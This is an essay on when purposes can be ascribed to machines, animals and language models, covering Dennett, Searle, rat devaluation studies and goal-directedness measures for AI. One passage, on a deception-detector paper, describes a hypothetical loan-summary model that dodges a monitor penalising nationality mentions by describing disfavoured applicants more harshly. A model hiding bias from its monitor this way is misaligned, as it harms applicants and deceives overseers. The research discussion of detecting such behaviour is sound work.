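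In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) distinguished between when it is legitimate to ascribe a belief or a want to a machine and when it is useful. The ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is useful when it helps us to understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or to repair or improve it. He thought such ascriptions were most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure is very incompletely known.

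For a given machine, McCarthy writes *B*(*s*, *p*) to mean that the machine believes the sentence *p* when it is in state *s*. Someone could assign beliefs to states in any way at all, so he proposed standards for judging a whole assignment:

- The beliefs should be as consistent as possible and include some of their own obvious consequences.
- They should change in reasonable ways, for example when the machine receives new information.
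- As far as possible, the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals.
- Of two assignments that account equally well for what the machine does, we should prefer the one with fewer beliefs.

The last standard ensures that a stone has no beliefs. If several assignments of beliefs are reasonably good, the machine has only the beliefs included in all of them.

McCarthy applied this to a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too warm, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it only three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He admitted that these ascriptions had only modest benefit and that he made them partly to provoke. Still, he pointed out that the same ascriptions apply to many designs that measure temperature in different ways.

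He found more use for them when his own house got too hot upstairs. He considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. It turned out that a controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck, so neither thermostat was mistaken. Asking what each device "believed" and "tried" to do quickly narrowed down where the fault lay.

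McCarthy then considered a program whose complete listing we have, so we could in principle work out everything it will do. He argued that we would still have reasons to ascribe beliefs and goals to it. We may be unable to observe its current state, and a simulation of the program and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly. We might also want to know something general about its behaviour that we could not learn from any finite number of simulations.

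To rule out ignorance of the mechanism, McCarthy imagined robots living in the Game of Life, a simple world invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells, each either on or off. A cell will be on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on now, or if it is on now and exactly two of them are. Otherwise it will be off. Patterns of cells can form working computers, and his robots are patterns of this kind. They know the rule that governs everything in their world, and may have a record of how it began.

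The robots still can't predict the future, because each is part of the world it simulates and its simulation runs more slowly than the world does. No shortcut could work in every case, because a robot with such a shortcut could predict its own next move and then make a different one. McCarthy claimed, without proof, that a robot would have to ascribe purposes and beliefs to the other robots to compete or cooperate with them successfully.

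He described all his reasons for ascribing beliefs as ways of coping with limits on what we can find out and predict. His robots know the mechanism perfectly but lack the time to calculate what it will do, so his account concedes less to the argument from ignorance than it may seem to. If that kind of ignorance is enough to explain why they talk of purposes, the harder question is whether a being without such limits would have any use for it.

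### What the Martians would miss

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time set on its dial, whether it contains gears or a chip. If someone has pumped the clock full of liquid helium, this assumption fails and we must return to the physical stance. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

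Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it really has them. Robert Nozick raised a difficulty by imagining Martians so clever that we are to them as thermostats are to engineers. By tracking every particle on Wall Street, they can predict days in advance where the Dow Jones index will close, without treating any stockbroker as someone who wants anything. This seems to imply that brokers have purposes only from the viewpoint of less clever observers.

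Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something real. Suppose a broker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict his finger movements and the vibrations of his vocal cords, but they may not see that countless other movements and sounds, even from other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Similarly, someone who knew every atom of one spark plug, but did not realise that a different sort would also work in the same socket, would not have understood the engine.

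The Martians could calculate the physics of a telephone call, a typed message and a nod across the trading floor separately and still not notice that all three are ways of ordering 500 shares. The three have little in common physically, and the nod may be more like a sneeze than like the typed message. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes a similar point about animals, which seek food in many ways in response to different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all of those behaviours and no others. By this standard, we gain little by ascribing a goal to one simple thermostat, because the bending of its strip already explains everything it does.

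Some regularities have nothing to do with purposes, so it also matters when a pattern counts as real. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, borrows a test from the mathematics of randomness: a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of them shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found it. His example is a picture of 900 black or white dots. Listing them one by one takes 900 bits, where a bit is a single yes-or-no answer. But suppose the picture has ten rows that each alternate between ten black dots and ten white ones, and a printing fault has changed nine dots. We can give the short rule and then list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to locate each one, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the exceptions take only

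9 × 10 = 90 bits

The pattern is real despite the errors. If the fault had changed about half the dots at random, both the saving and the pattern would be gone.

Dennett applies this to a chess computer built in the Game of Life. By one estimate, a pattern capable of running such a program would contain about ten trillion cells. Anyone who knows the rule can work out every later state of the grid without error, but the calculation would be enormously long. Someone who recognises the pattern as a chess player can probably predict the same outcome in her head by working out white's best move. She may sometimes be wrong, since the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the machine. But this world is deterministic and everything in it can be observed, so when she says that the computer is trying to achieve checkmate, she is not making up for anyone's ignorance of the mechanism.

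A short description is not enough to show that something has a purpose. A salt crystal's regular structure can be described briefly, but the crystal isn't trying to be regular. Dennett also requires that we pick out the pattern by asking what would serve a goal. A lectern could still pass this test if we said it stays put because it wants to remain at the centre of the civilised world. Dennett excludes it because we already knew it would stay put and chose the desire to fit. Likewise, saying that a marble in a bowl "wants" to reach the bottom predicts nothing that an elementary knowledge of gravity doesn't. Some AI researchers have since tried to measure how much assuming a goal helps to predict a program's behaviour.

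Dennett's view conflicts with the idea that every action has one true purpose. He accepts that two interpretations of a person could be equally good and better than any others, in which case there is no fact about which is right. Suppose "he mowed his lawn for revenge" and "he mowed it because the morning suited him" predicted everything Al did or would have done equally well. Davidson and Sehon would both say there was still a fact about why he mowed. Dennett would have to deny this, though he thinks such ties hardly matter in practice for creatures as complicated as people.

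### Searle's thirsty lawn

John Searle thought that an account like Dennett's confuses really having a mental state with behaving as if one had it. Both were writing about intentionality, the way beliefs and desires are about something. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle calls the mind's intentionality intrinsic and that of words derived, because words mean something only through the minds of those who use them. A third case is only "as if", as when a gardener says that her lawn is thirsty but doesn't mean that the grass wants to drink. Searle argued that if behaving as if one had a mind were enough for having one, everything would have a mind, since even water running downhill behaves as if it were looking for the easiest way to the bottom.

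Dennett has a similar example. An electrician once told him that lightning wants to find the best way to ground, and that you can protect an underground pump by giving it a better path. Dennett counts this among the worst cases of the intentional stance but says it works a little, and he doesn't think we could ever sort real believers from things it is merely useful to treat that way. Searle's answer seems better here. The electrician's advice is sound because of how current flows, and no one would expect the lightning to change its path if it learned that the pump was broken.

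Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that running a program is not enough to give a machine genuine intentionality, because a person could carry out the same steps without the relevant understanding. In his example, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules. Searle concluded that only a mechanism with causal powers equal to those of the brain could produce intentionality.

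Searle's objection does not support the argument from ignorance. A gardener who knows exactly why grass wilts can still call her lawn thirsty, and a physiologist who understood everything about thirst would still sometimes be thirsty. For Searle, knowing the mechanism might show us which things really have desires without showing that nothing does.

The objection also applies more directly to beliefs and desires than to purposes. A thermostat may have the purpose of keeping a room warm without desiring a warm room. But in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle went further and said that even the heart has a function only relative to an observer. He accepted as a plain fact that the heart pumps blood, but argued that we say it is *for* pumping blood because we value survival. Wright and the supporters of the organisational approach would disagree, since they try to ground the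 function in how the heart came to be there or how it helps to keep the body going. Neither account mentions anyone's values, so Searle would have to show that both rely on them implicitly.

Dennett would rather describe what a thermostat lacks than draw a sharp line. The same control box could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so it is a stretch to say that its states are about heat. Suppose engineers gave the thermostat a camera that could recognise shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. The thermostat would then be much harder to connect to a train, and it would be more reasonable to say that it had beliefs about this room. Searle could reply that a thousand such additions would still produce only as-if beliefs. But they would give the thermostat more ways to keep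 the room warm and to compensate when something went wrong, which is what matters for having a goal, whether or not it has a mind.

### Seeing purposes that are not there

People do see purposes where there are none. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short silent film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle, part of which opened and closed like a door. They asked 34 of the students simply to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described living things, usually people, who chased, fought and escaped from one another. Anyone could see that the film showed only shapes, so the students were not misled by ignorance of what was on the screen.

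In *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies* (2013), Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston asked about 80 physical scientists from leading American universities to judge whether explanations were true or false. The test sentences explained natural things by purposes that scientists reject, for example that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. Some of the scientists had only about three seconds for each sentence, while others could take as long as they liked.

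The hurried scientists accepted more of these false explanations than the unhurried ones, but they remained highly accurate on control sentences with obvious answers. Undergraduates and other adults showed the same effect and accepted more false explanations overall. In a second study, the scientists did no better than scholars in the humanities. People who had the relevant knowledge still accepted explanations that appeal to purpose when they had no time to use that knowledge. This is a problem for the claim that talk of purpose fades as knowledge grows, and it gives us good reason to distrust our first impressions.

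Such mistakes may have an evolutionary explanation. The psychologist Justin Barrett proposed that we detect agents too readily because missing one is more dangerous than imagining one, according to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026). Running from a bush that is only moving in the wind does little harm, but ignoring one that hides a predator can be fatal.

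Someone can be wrong most of the time and still be responding to something real. Suppose a walker hears 100 rustles in the undergrowth, 4 from bears and 96 from the wind, and takes fright at all 4 bears and 26 of the gusts. She is wrong 26 times out of 30. But she never misses a bear, and about 13% of the rustles that frighten her come from bears, compared with 4% of all rustles. Her many false alarms don't show that there are no bears.

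Barrett's explanation even seems to depend on some purposes being real. Our ancestors benefited from being jumpy because some of the animals around them really were hunting. A hunting animal will follow you when you run the other way, which a falling rock won't do. Someone who doubts all purposes could call the animal merely a dangerous moving body, but that description fits the rock too and leaves out this difference.

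People can also fail to see an intention that is there. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, asked 59 Mandarin speakers to read short exchanges. In one, a speaker says that she ate fried chicken all day, and the reply is "You ate so healthily!" The researchers told 30 participants that a person had written the replies and 29 that an AI companion had. The second group was significantly less likely to interpret such replies as irony. The researchers had prepared all the replies in advance and had checked with other readers that replies like this one seemed ironic. Participants who took one for a misunderstanding therefore missed the irony because of what they believed about its source.

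We can tell true attributions of purpose from false ones by asking the question that separated Spinoza's stone from a murderer's: would the movement have changed if its apparent target had moved or been absent? If Heider and Simmel had cut the small triangle out of every frame of their finished film, the large one would have charged across the screen in exactly the same way. A cat chasing a mouse turns when the mouse turns, and we can check this without knowing how the cat's brain works.

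## Testing for goals in animals

Watching whether an animal's movements follow its target works well for a cat chasing a mouse, but less well for a rat pressing a lever for food, because the lever stays still and the rat makes the same movement whether it is trying to get food or pressing out of habit. Psychologists who study learning call the pressing goal-directed if the rat presses to get the food, and a habit if the lever or the box triggers it regardless of what follows. This use of "goal-directed" is narrower than the one that covers thermostats. To tell goal-directed pressing from habit, experimenters change how much the rat likes the food, or whether pressing produces it, and see whether the rat presses less.

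### Spoiling the food

Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe an early experiment that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. It had three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food, either sugar pellets or grain pellets. The other kind arrived from time to time whatever they did.
2. The experimenters removed the lever and made the rats ill after they had eaten one kind of pellet, until they refused to eat it. For some rats this was the kind they had earned by pressing, and for others it was the free kind.
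3. The experimenters put the lever back and counted presses, but delivered no food.

Rats that had come to dislike the food they used to earn by pressing a lever pressed it less than rats that had come to dislike the food they used to get for free. Psychologists call this test outcome devaluation.

All the rats had been ill and had lost their taste for one kind of pellet, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference between the two groups. They also couldn't have associated pressing with sickness, because the lever was absent when they fell ill. They seem to have combined two things they learned separately, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are horrible. A bacterium swimming towards food responds to the nutrient in the water around it. But both groups of rats faced the same lever with no food in sight, so the difference between them must have come from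 what they had learned.

Withholding the food during the test matters because even rats that press out of habit can learn to press less if each press delivers a pellet they dislike. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats given amphetamine before training kept pressing in the test without food, although they visited the food tray less, which shows that they no longer liked the pellets. When pressing began to deliver pellets again, the rats that had received no other drug pressed less. If the test had included pellets from the start, their habit would have looked like goal-directed action.

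Punishment of a habit could also explain why Butterfill's rat slowed down only when the sugar solution arrived. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues avoided this problem in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. They trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then tested them without food when they were no longer hungry. Only rats that had eaten the pellets while not hungry, between training and testing, pressed less. Punishment can't explain this result, because no pellets arrived during the test. A rat apparently has to learn what a food is like when it isn't hungry before its loss of hunger affects its pressing. This fits Butterfill's suggestion that his rat did not yet know about its aversion.

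It also means a negative result can mislead. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, imagine a researcher who makes hungry rats thirsty, sees no change in how they work for sugar solution, and concludes that they aren't acting on a desire for it. She would be wrong if the rats had never tried the solution while thirsty.

### How an action becomes a habit

In 1982, Adams reported that long training can remove the effect of devaluation. Highly practiced rats that no longer liked the food pressed about as much as rats that still did. According to Bouton's *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (2021), a habit can form after about 360 rewarded presses in the usual kind of experiment, where a rat can press throughout a long session. But when Bouton and his colleagues rewarded rats only for pressing during a 30-second tone, the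 pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewards. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that could work for alcohol remained sensitive to its value after at least 100 sessions, though individual rats varied.

The schedule linking presses to food also matters. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after a certain time on average, and the next press collects it. The first attempts to show a devaluation effect in rats all used interval schedules, and all failed.

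Suppose each press on a ratio schedule has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a pellet. A rat that presses 20 times a minute gets an average of one pellet a minute, and if it presses 40 times it gets two. For interval schedules, Perez and Dickinson give a widely accepted formula,

*Y* = *B* / (*tB* + *a*)

where *B* is the number of presses a minute, *Y* is the number of pellets a minute, *t* is the average interval in minutes, and *a* is a number that depends on how the animal spaces its presses. If *t* and *a* are both 1, then 20 presses a minute bring in 0.95 pellets and 40 presses bring in 0.98. The rat has doubled its effort for almost nothing.

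In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues matched rats on ratio and interval schedules so that each press was equally likely to produce food. Devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio group but not in the interval group, and the same happened when they matched how often food arrived. Dickinson concluded that habits form when the animal no longer experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets, not because of the amount of training as such. Long training can remove that experience on any schedule, because a practised rat presses at a steady rate.

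Bouton proposes instead that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. In his group's experiments, rats formed a habit if they could earn food during every tone, but not if they could earn it during only half the tones, even when the total number of rewards was the same. Dickinson's theory doesn't obviously predict this difference, since both groups did most of their pressing and got most of their food while the tone was on. Neither theory implies that all of an animal's behavior becomes habitual. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* describes mice that, after long training, pressed a lever regardless of the reward's value but licked and checked for the reward less once it lost its value.

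The effect of long training has been hard to reproduce in people. Tricomi and colleagues had volunteers press keys for M&Ms or Fritos, in one session or in six sessions over three days, and then eat one of the snacks until they had had enough. With more training, the volunteers' key presses depended less on whether they still wanted the snack. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to produce habits by extra training, including attempts to repeat this experiment. *The evaluation of devaluation* used money instead of snacks and also found no effect of extra training. It suggests that some apparent habits in earlier experiments arose because the devaluation had not worked. In those cases, people who kept pressing the key may still have wanted the reward and been pressing in order to get it.

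Time to think may also hide a habit. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people switching between two sets of learned responses were biased towards the set they had practised more, but mainly when they responded within about a second. The bias had largely gone when they took two and a half to three seconds. The failures with human volunteers therefore leave it uncertain how quickly practice makes people inflexible, but they do not cast doubt on the original finding that a rat's pressing can depend on what it wants.

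### Breaking the link between act and outcome

A second kind of test leaves the food as attractive as ever but changes whether the act produces it. Suppose that in any second when a rat presses, it has a 5% chance of getting a pellet, and that otherwise it has none. Pressing raises its chance of food by

5% − 0% = 5 percentage points

In a procedure called contingency degradation, the experimenter now starts to deliver free pellets, with a 5% chance in each second when the rat does not press. The chance of food after a press is still 5%, so pressing no longer makes a difference. A rat that presses in order to get food no longer needs to press, whereas a habit built up by past rewards should continue for a while. In a harsher version, called an omission schedule, pressing cancels food that would have come if the animal had done nothing.

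*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports both kinds of test on mice that pressed a lever for a flavoured drink. To devalue the drink, experimenters let the mice have as much of it as they liked for 45 minutes beforehand. Mice with limited training adjusted to the devaluation and to an omission schedule, but mice with long training did not. People were again more flexible in the three experiments described in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, where pressing a key first raised the chance of a reward and later lowered it. Volunteers with three days of extra training reduced their pressing as much as those with less practice.

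Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever it pecked. The pecking died away, so food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It completed two full cycles in 40 trials. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had suggested that an animal might keep approaching fruitlessly because it still gets food often enough to go on believing that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this doesn't fit the cycles, because the pigeon started pecking again after getting food on trials when it hadn't pecked.

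The pigeon would presumably have pecked somewhere else if the signal had moved, so its pecks were directed at the signal. But it was not pecking in order to get food, or it would have learned to stop. Devaluation alone might not reveal this, since an animal's responses to a signal for food can also weaken when the food loses its value. Psychologists therefore count behaviour as goal-directed if it meets two conditions:

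- It changes when the value of the outcome to the animal changes.
- It changes when the act no longer produces the outcome.

Heyes and Dickinson link the first condition to a desire for the outcome and the second to a belief that the act causes it. They also argue that such tests need artificial situations, because evolution has fitted animals to their normal surroundings, where behaviour that involves no beliefs or desires can look rational.

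### The wasp and the cricket

The best-known artificial test of an insect involves a digger wasp called Sphex, which feeds its young on paralysed crickets. In the engineer Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version, the wasp leaves a cricket at the edge of her burrow, goes inside as if to check that all is well, and comes out to drag it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the edge and goes inside again. Wooldridge reported that this once happened forty times, and that the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.

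Dennett has used the story for decades. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical, and in his 1984 book *Elbow Room*, Dennett used the word to describe a common fear about free will, that we might be sphexish too, only less obviously. Millikan wrote that the wasp "seems not to understand the purpose of its own activity".

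In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traces the anecdote to an 1879 report by the French naturalist Henri Fabre and finds that the results were mixed from the start. The table shows what Fabre and later observers saw when they kept moving the prey.

| Observer | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre | Yellow-winged Sphex | One wasp repeated the visit forty times. In another colony, wasps soon dragged the cricket straight in. |
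| George and Elizabeth Peckham | An American Sphex | On three different days, one wasp dragged the prey in after no more than seven repeats. |
| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repeats before the wasp dragged the prey in |
| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Brockmann | Great golden digger | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the visit all fifteen times, 10 broke the loop, 5 gave up looking for the prey, and 4 did not finish for other reasons. |

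Wooldridge's probable source mentioned the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but he left it out.

Some of the repetition may also be useful. Teschner noticed that some wasps enter the burrow to turn round, so that they come out head first and can seize the prey. Brockmann thought that going back in was almost certainly an adaptive response to prey that easily gets stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards. An observer who assumes the wasp is only inspecting the burrow will underestimate how useful the visit is.

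When Fabre moved the cricket, he learned how the wasp behaved when circumstances changed, not how her nervous system worked. Behavioral evidence of this kind can count for a purpose as well as against one, so the story doesn't support the idea that purposes vanish once we learn the mechanism. His trick also meets neither of the two conditions for testing a goal, because he did not make the cricket less valuable to her or prevent dragging from getting it into the burrow. So even forty repeats don't show that she had no goal. Breaking the loop doesn't prove that she had one either, since a response may weaken just because it has happened many times in a row.

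Baerends and his wife made a more informative discovery about *Ammophila adriaansei*, a wasp that looks after several nests at once. They replaced its burrows with plaster ones so they could change how many caterpillars were inside. A wasp that found fewer caterpillars on her inspection brought more food for the rest of that day, and even the next. She was compensating for a shortage, as a goal-directed system does in the broad sense. But she may have been following a fixed rule about how many caterpillars to fetch after each inspection, without expecting that fetching them would achieve anything.

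### A goal with a known mechanism

Evidence from rats and mice shows that a goal can control an animal's behaviour, and researchers have begun to find out how the brain makes this possible. According to Bouton, as an action becomes a habit, control moves from one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, to an outer part, nearer the side. Different areas of the prefrontal cortex are also involved. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports that silencing the outer part of the striatum made mice with long training flexible again.

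These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that we speak of an animal's goals only until we know the mechanism. Researchers needed devaluation tests to identify the goal-directed presses before they could discover which parts of the brain controlled them. Once the brain region is known, it is still true that one rat pressed for the sugar and another out of habit.

A rat that passes both tests resembles an agent in Davidson's theory, because it wants the pellets and has learned that pressing produces them. But the tests don't show that it can think of the food's value or the effect of pressing as a reason to press, so its action could still be unreflective in Butterfill's sense.

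People can pass such tests without weighing reasons, too. Someone who was sick after eating prawns may walk past the prawn sandwiches the next day without thinking about it. If a colleague asked her why, she could say that the prawns had made her ill, and then wonder whether it might have been the mayonnaise. Neither devaluation nor contingency degradation gives a rat an opportunity to offer a reason or question it.

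## Testing for goals and reasons in computer programs

An experimenter can return a computer program to exactly the same starting state, change one thing and run it again, and she can record everything that happens inside it. She can't do either with a rat. Researchers have used both advantages to look for goals, especially in language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Language models also write out reasons, so researchers can test whether those reasons made any difference to what the models did.

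### How much a goal helps to predict

Dennett's intentional stance suggests that we may treat something as having a goal when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much it helps by comparing two predictions of the same behaviour, one made by supposing that the thing is trying to maximise some utility (a number representing how good each outcome is) and the other by supposing that it chooses at random.

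The first prediction doesn't assume that the thing always succeeds. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal and how reliably the thing reaches it. For a single choice, this gives option *d* in situation *s* the probability

*q*(*d* | *s*) = exp(*βU*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(*βU*(*d*′, *s*))

where *U* is the expected utility of an option, the sum covers all the options, and *β* says how reliably the thing picks the better ones. If *β* is 0, it chooses at random. The score uses whichever *β* predicts the actual behaviour best:

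score = max over *β* of the average of [log₂ *q*(*d* | *s*) − log₂ (1/*n*)]

Here *n* is the number of options, and the average is over the system's actual behavior. If the system makes several choices, their terms are summed.

Suppose that a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, equally often the left and the right, and that it goes to the cheese side 9 times in 10. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.9. (If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, *β* is about 1.1.) The average logarithm of this prediction is

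0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.469

A random prediction gives each side a probability of ½, whose logarithm is −1. The score is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. A mouse that split its choices evenly would score 0, and one that always went to the cheese would score 1.

A mouse that avoided the cheese 9 times in 10 would also score 0.531, because a negative *β* predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since the score measures how unlikely the result was to be an accident, but they note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Easy goals produce low scores for a similar reason. In one of their experiments, a program moved around a simulated grid towards a target area. As they enlarged the area, even perfect play scored lower, because more ways of moving would have ended there.

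Because the measure compares a goal with random choice, it counts even a marble in a bowl as goal-directed. If the marble is released to the left or right of the bottom, and the direction in which it rolls is treated as its choice, it scores a full bit, although gravity predicts its path just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention an earlier method, by Laurent Orseau and others, that tests whether a system is better described as an agent or as "just a device". Comparing a goal with a mechanical rule, rather than with chance, seems a fairer test of whether the goal adds anything.

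### Reflexes and acts done for their effects

A mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese out of habit could also score 0.531. We need to change something, as with the rats, to find out whether the mouse is after the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that their score covers only the situations in which someone has observed the system, and that a goal that predicts behaviour well in those situations may predict it badly in others.

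Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, face the same problem with deception. A stick insect fools predators just by looking like a twig. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then go out to play, perhaps only because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think, and would play differently if she expected something else. They suggest testing whether the dog is more like the insect or the poker player by watching what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that is some evidence of a conditioned response.

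Smith and colleagues give the example of a language model that summarises loan applications for another copy of itself, which makes the decision. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It came to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. The model might work out how to hide its bias each time, or it might have acquired a tendency to write harshly about some nationalities. The summaries alone are not enough to tell which. Smith and colleagues expect the second, simpler explanation to be right, given how narrow the training was, but say that further experiments are needed to find out.

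In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) ascribes agency to a system to the extent that it adapts robustly to achieve coherent goals in a range of environments. He points out that language models may change their behavior because of irrelevant details in the wording of a request. If a thermostat stopped heating when someone repainted the room, we would similarly doubt that it responded only to temperature.

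### Ability and effort

A mouse with a poor sense of smell might find the cheese only 6 times in 10. It would score 0.029 bits, however hard it was trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how far a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

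Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, and the model's skill at measuring blocks should let it average 17 cm. If its towers actually average 16 cm, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall, on average, as its measuring allows.

The experiments took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues tested how well it could measure by having it estimate the height of one block in a separate task. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured every block that well. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. In some of these, a fifth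 of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted it. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, then went ahead without doing so and built towers that were not the best available. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

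The models may cope badly with long tasks. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, and they generally did better than when they had to organise the work themselves. Alternatively, developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, in which case a model that stopped measuring early may have been serving a different goal, not lacking one. Everitt and colleagues say that the score covers only the goal in the instructions, which is a derived purpose. All eight models are also old, so the findings are better evidence that a program can have an ability without fully using it than evidence about how hard current models work.

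### Looking for goals inside a program

Another approach is to look for signs of a goal in a program's internal workings. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares two ways of producing a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. The first method picks a policy at random. The second picks a reward at random and then finds a policy that does nearly as well as possible at earning it. The paper calls a policy goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely than the first to produce it. If both methods are equally common and a trained classifier gives a 90% probability that a policy came from the second, then the second is estimated to be 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely as the first to produce that policy.

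They also compare rewards that come at most steps with rewards that come at only a few, because they expect a program to have to look further ahead to earn rare ones. As a rough substitute for this comparison in language models, they trained copies of Meta's Llama 2 on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every word or word fragment in a solution, and others from only one or ten chosen at random. A classifier then learned to tell the copies apart by their internal activity, and could still do so for copies trained on a different set of problems. In preliminary results, its accuracy was above 70% for the copies that had learned from every word or fragment.

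The experiment shows that the way a model was trained leaves traces in its activity, but not that these are traces of a goal. That conclusion relies on the untested assumption that learning from one fragment in each solution makes a model more goal-directed.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such classifiers could find goals. Two systems can pursue the same goal by entirely different internal means. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without anything in its head that represents cheese. As evidence, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and gave the strengths of each network's connections to a classifier. It did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. They accept that a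 different kind of classifier might have done better. Theirs also never saw the networks running, whereas Xu and Rivera's worked from activity.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues combined both approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. They used ten mazes for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, and the model tried each maze ten times. It made more mistakes in larger and denser mazes. Rotating a maze, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no statistically significant difference, so in these respects the model showed the robustness that Ward asks for.

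In another test, the model needed a key to get through a locked door, and it fetched the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. This resembles contingency degradation, since fetching the key no longer helped, and the large drop suggests that the model had mostly fetched it to get through the door. The pickups that remained look more like habit. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress, as in many games.

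They also trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. It identified what was in each square about 70% of the time and placed the goal, on average, within two squares of its true position. They then checked the model's moves against this decoded map. On average, 82.5% of all moves were the best available on that map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze. They conclude that many of the mistakes came from an imprecise internal representation of the maze rather than from the lack of a goal.

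That may be right, but the figures need careful interpretation. In a maze with few walls, two of the four possible moves usually bring you closer to the goal, so a mistaken move often fits an inaccurate map by chance. The moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded map, about 87% of the time. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to having reduced a blurred position to a single square.

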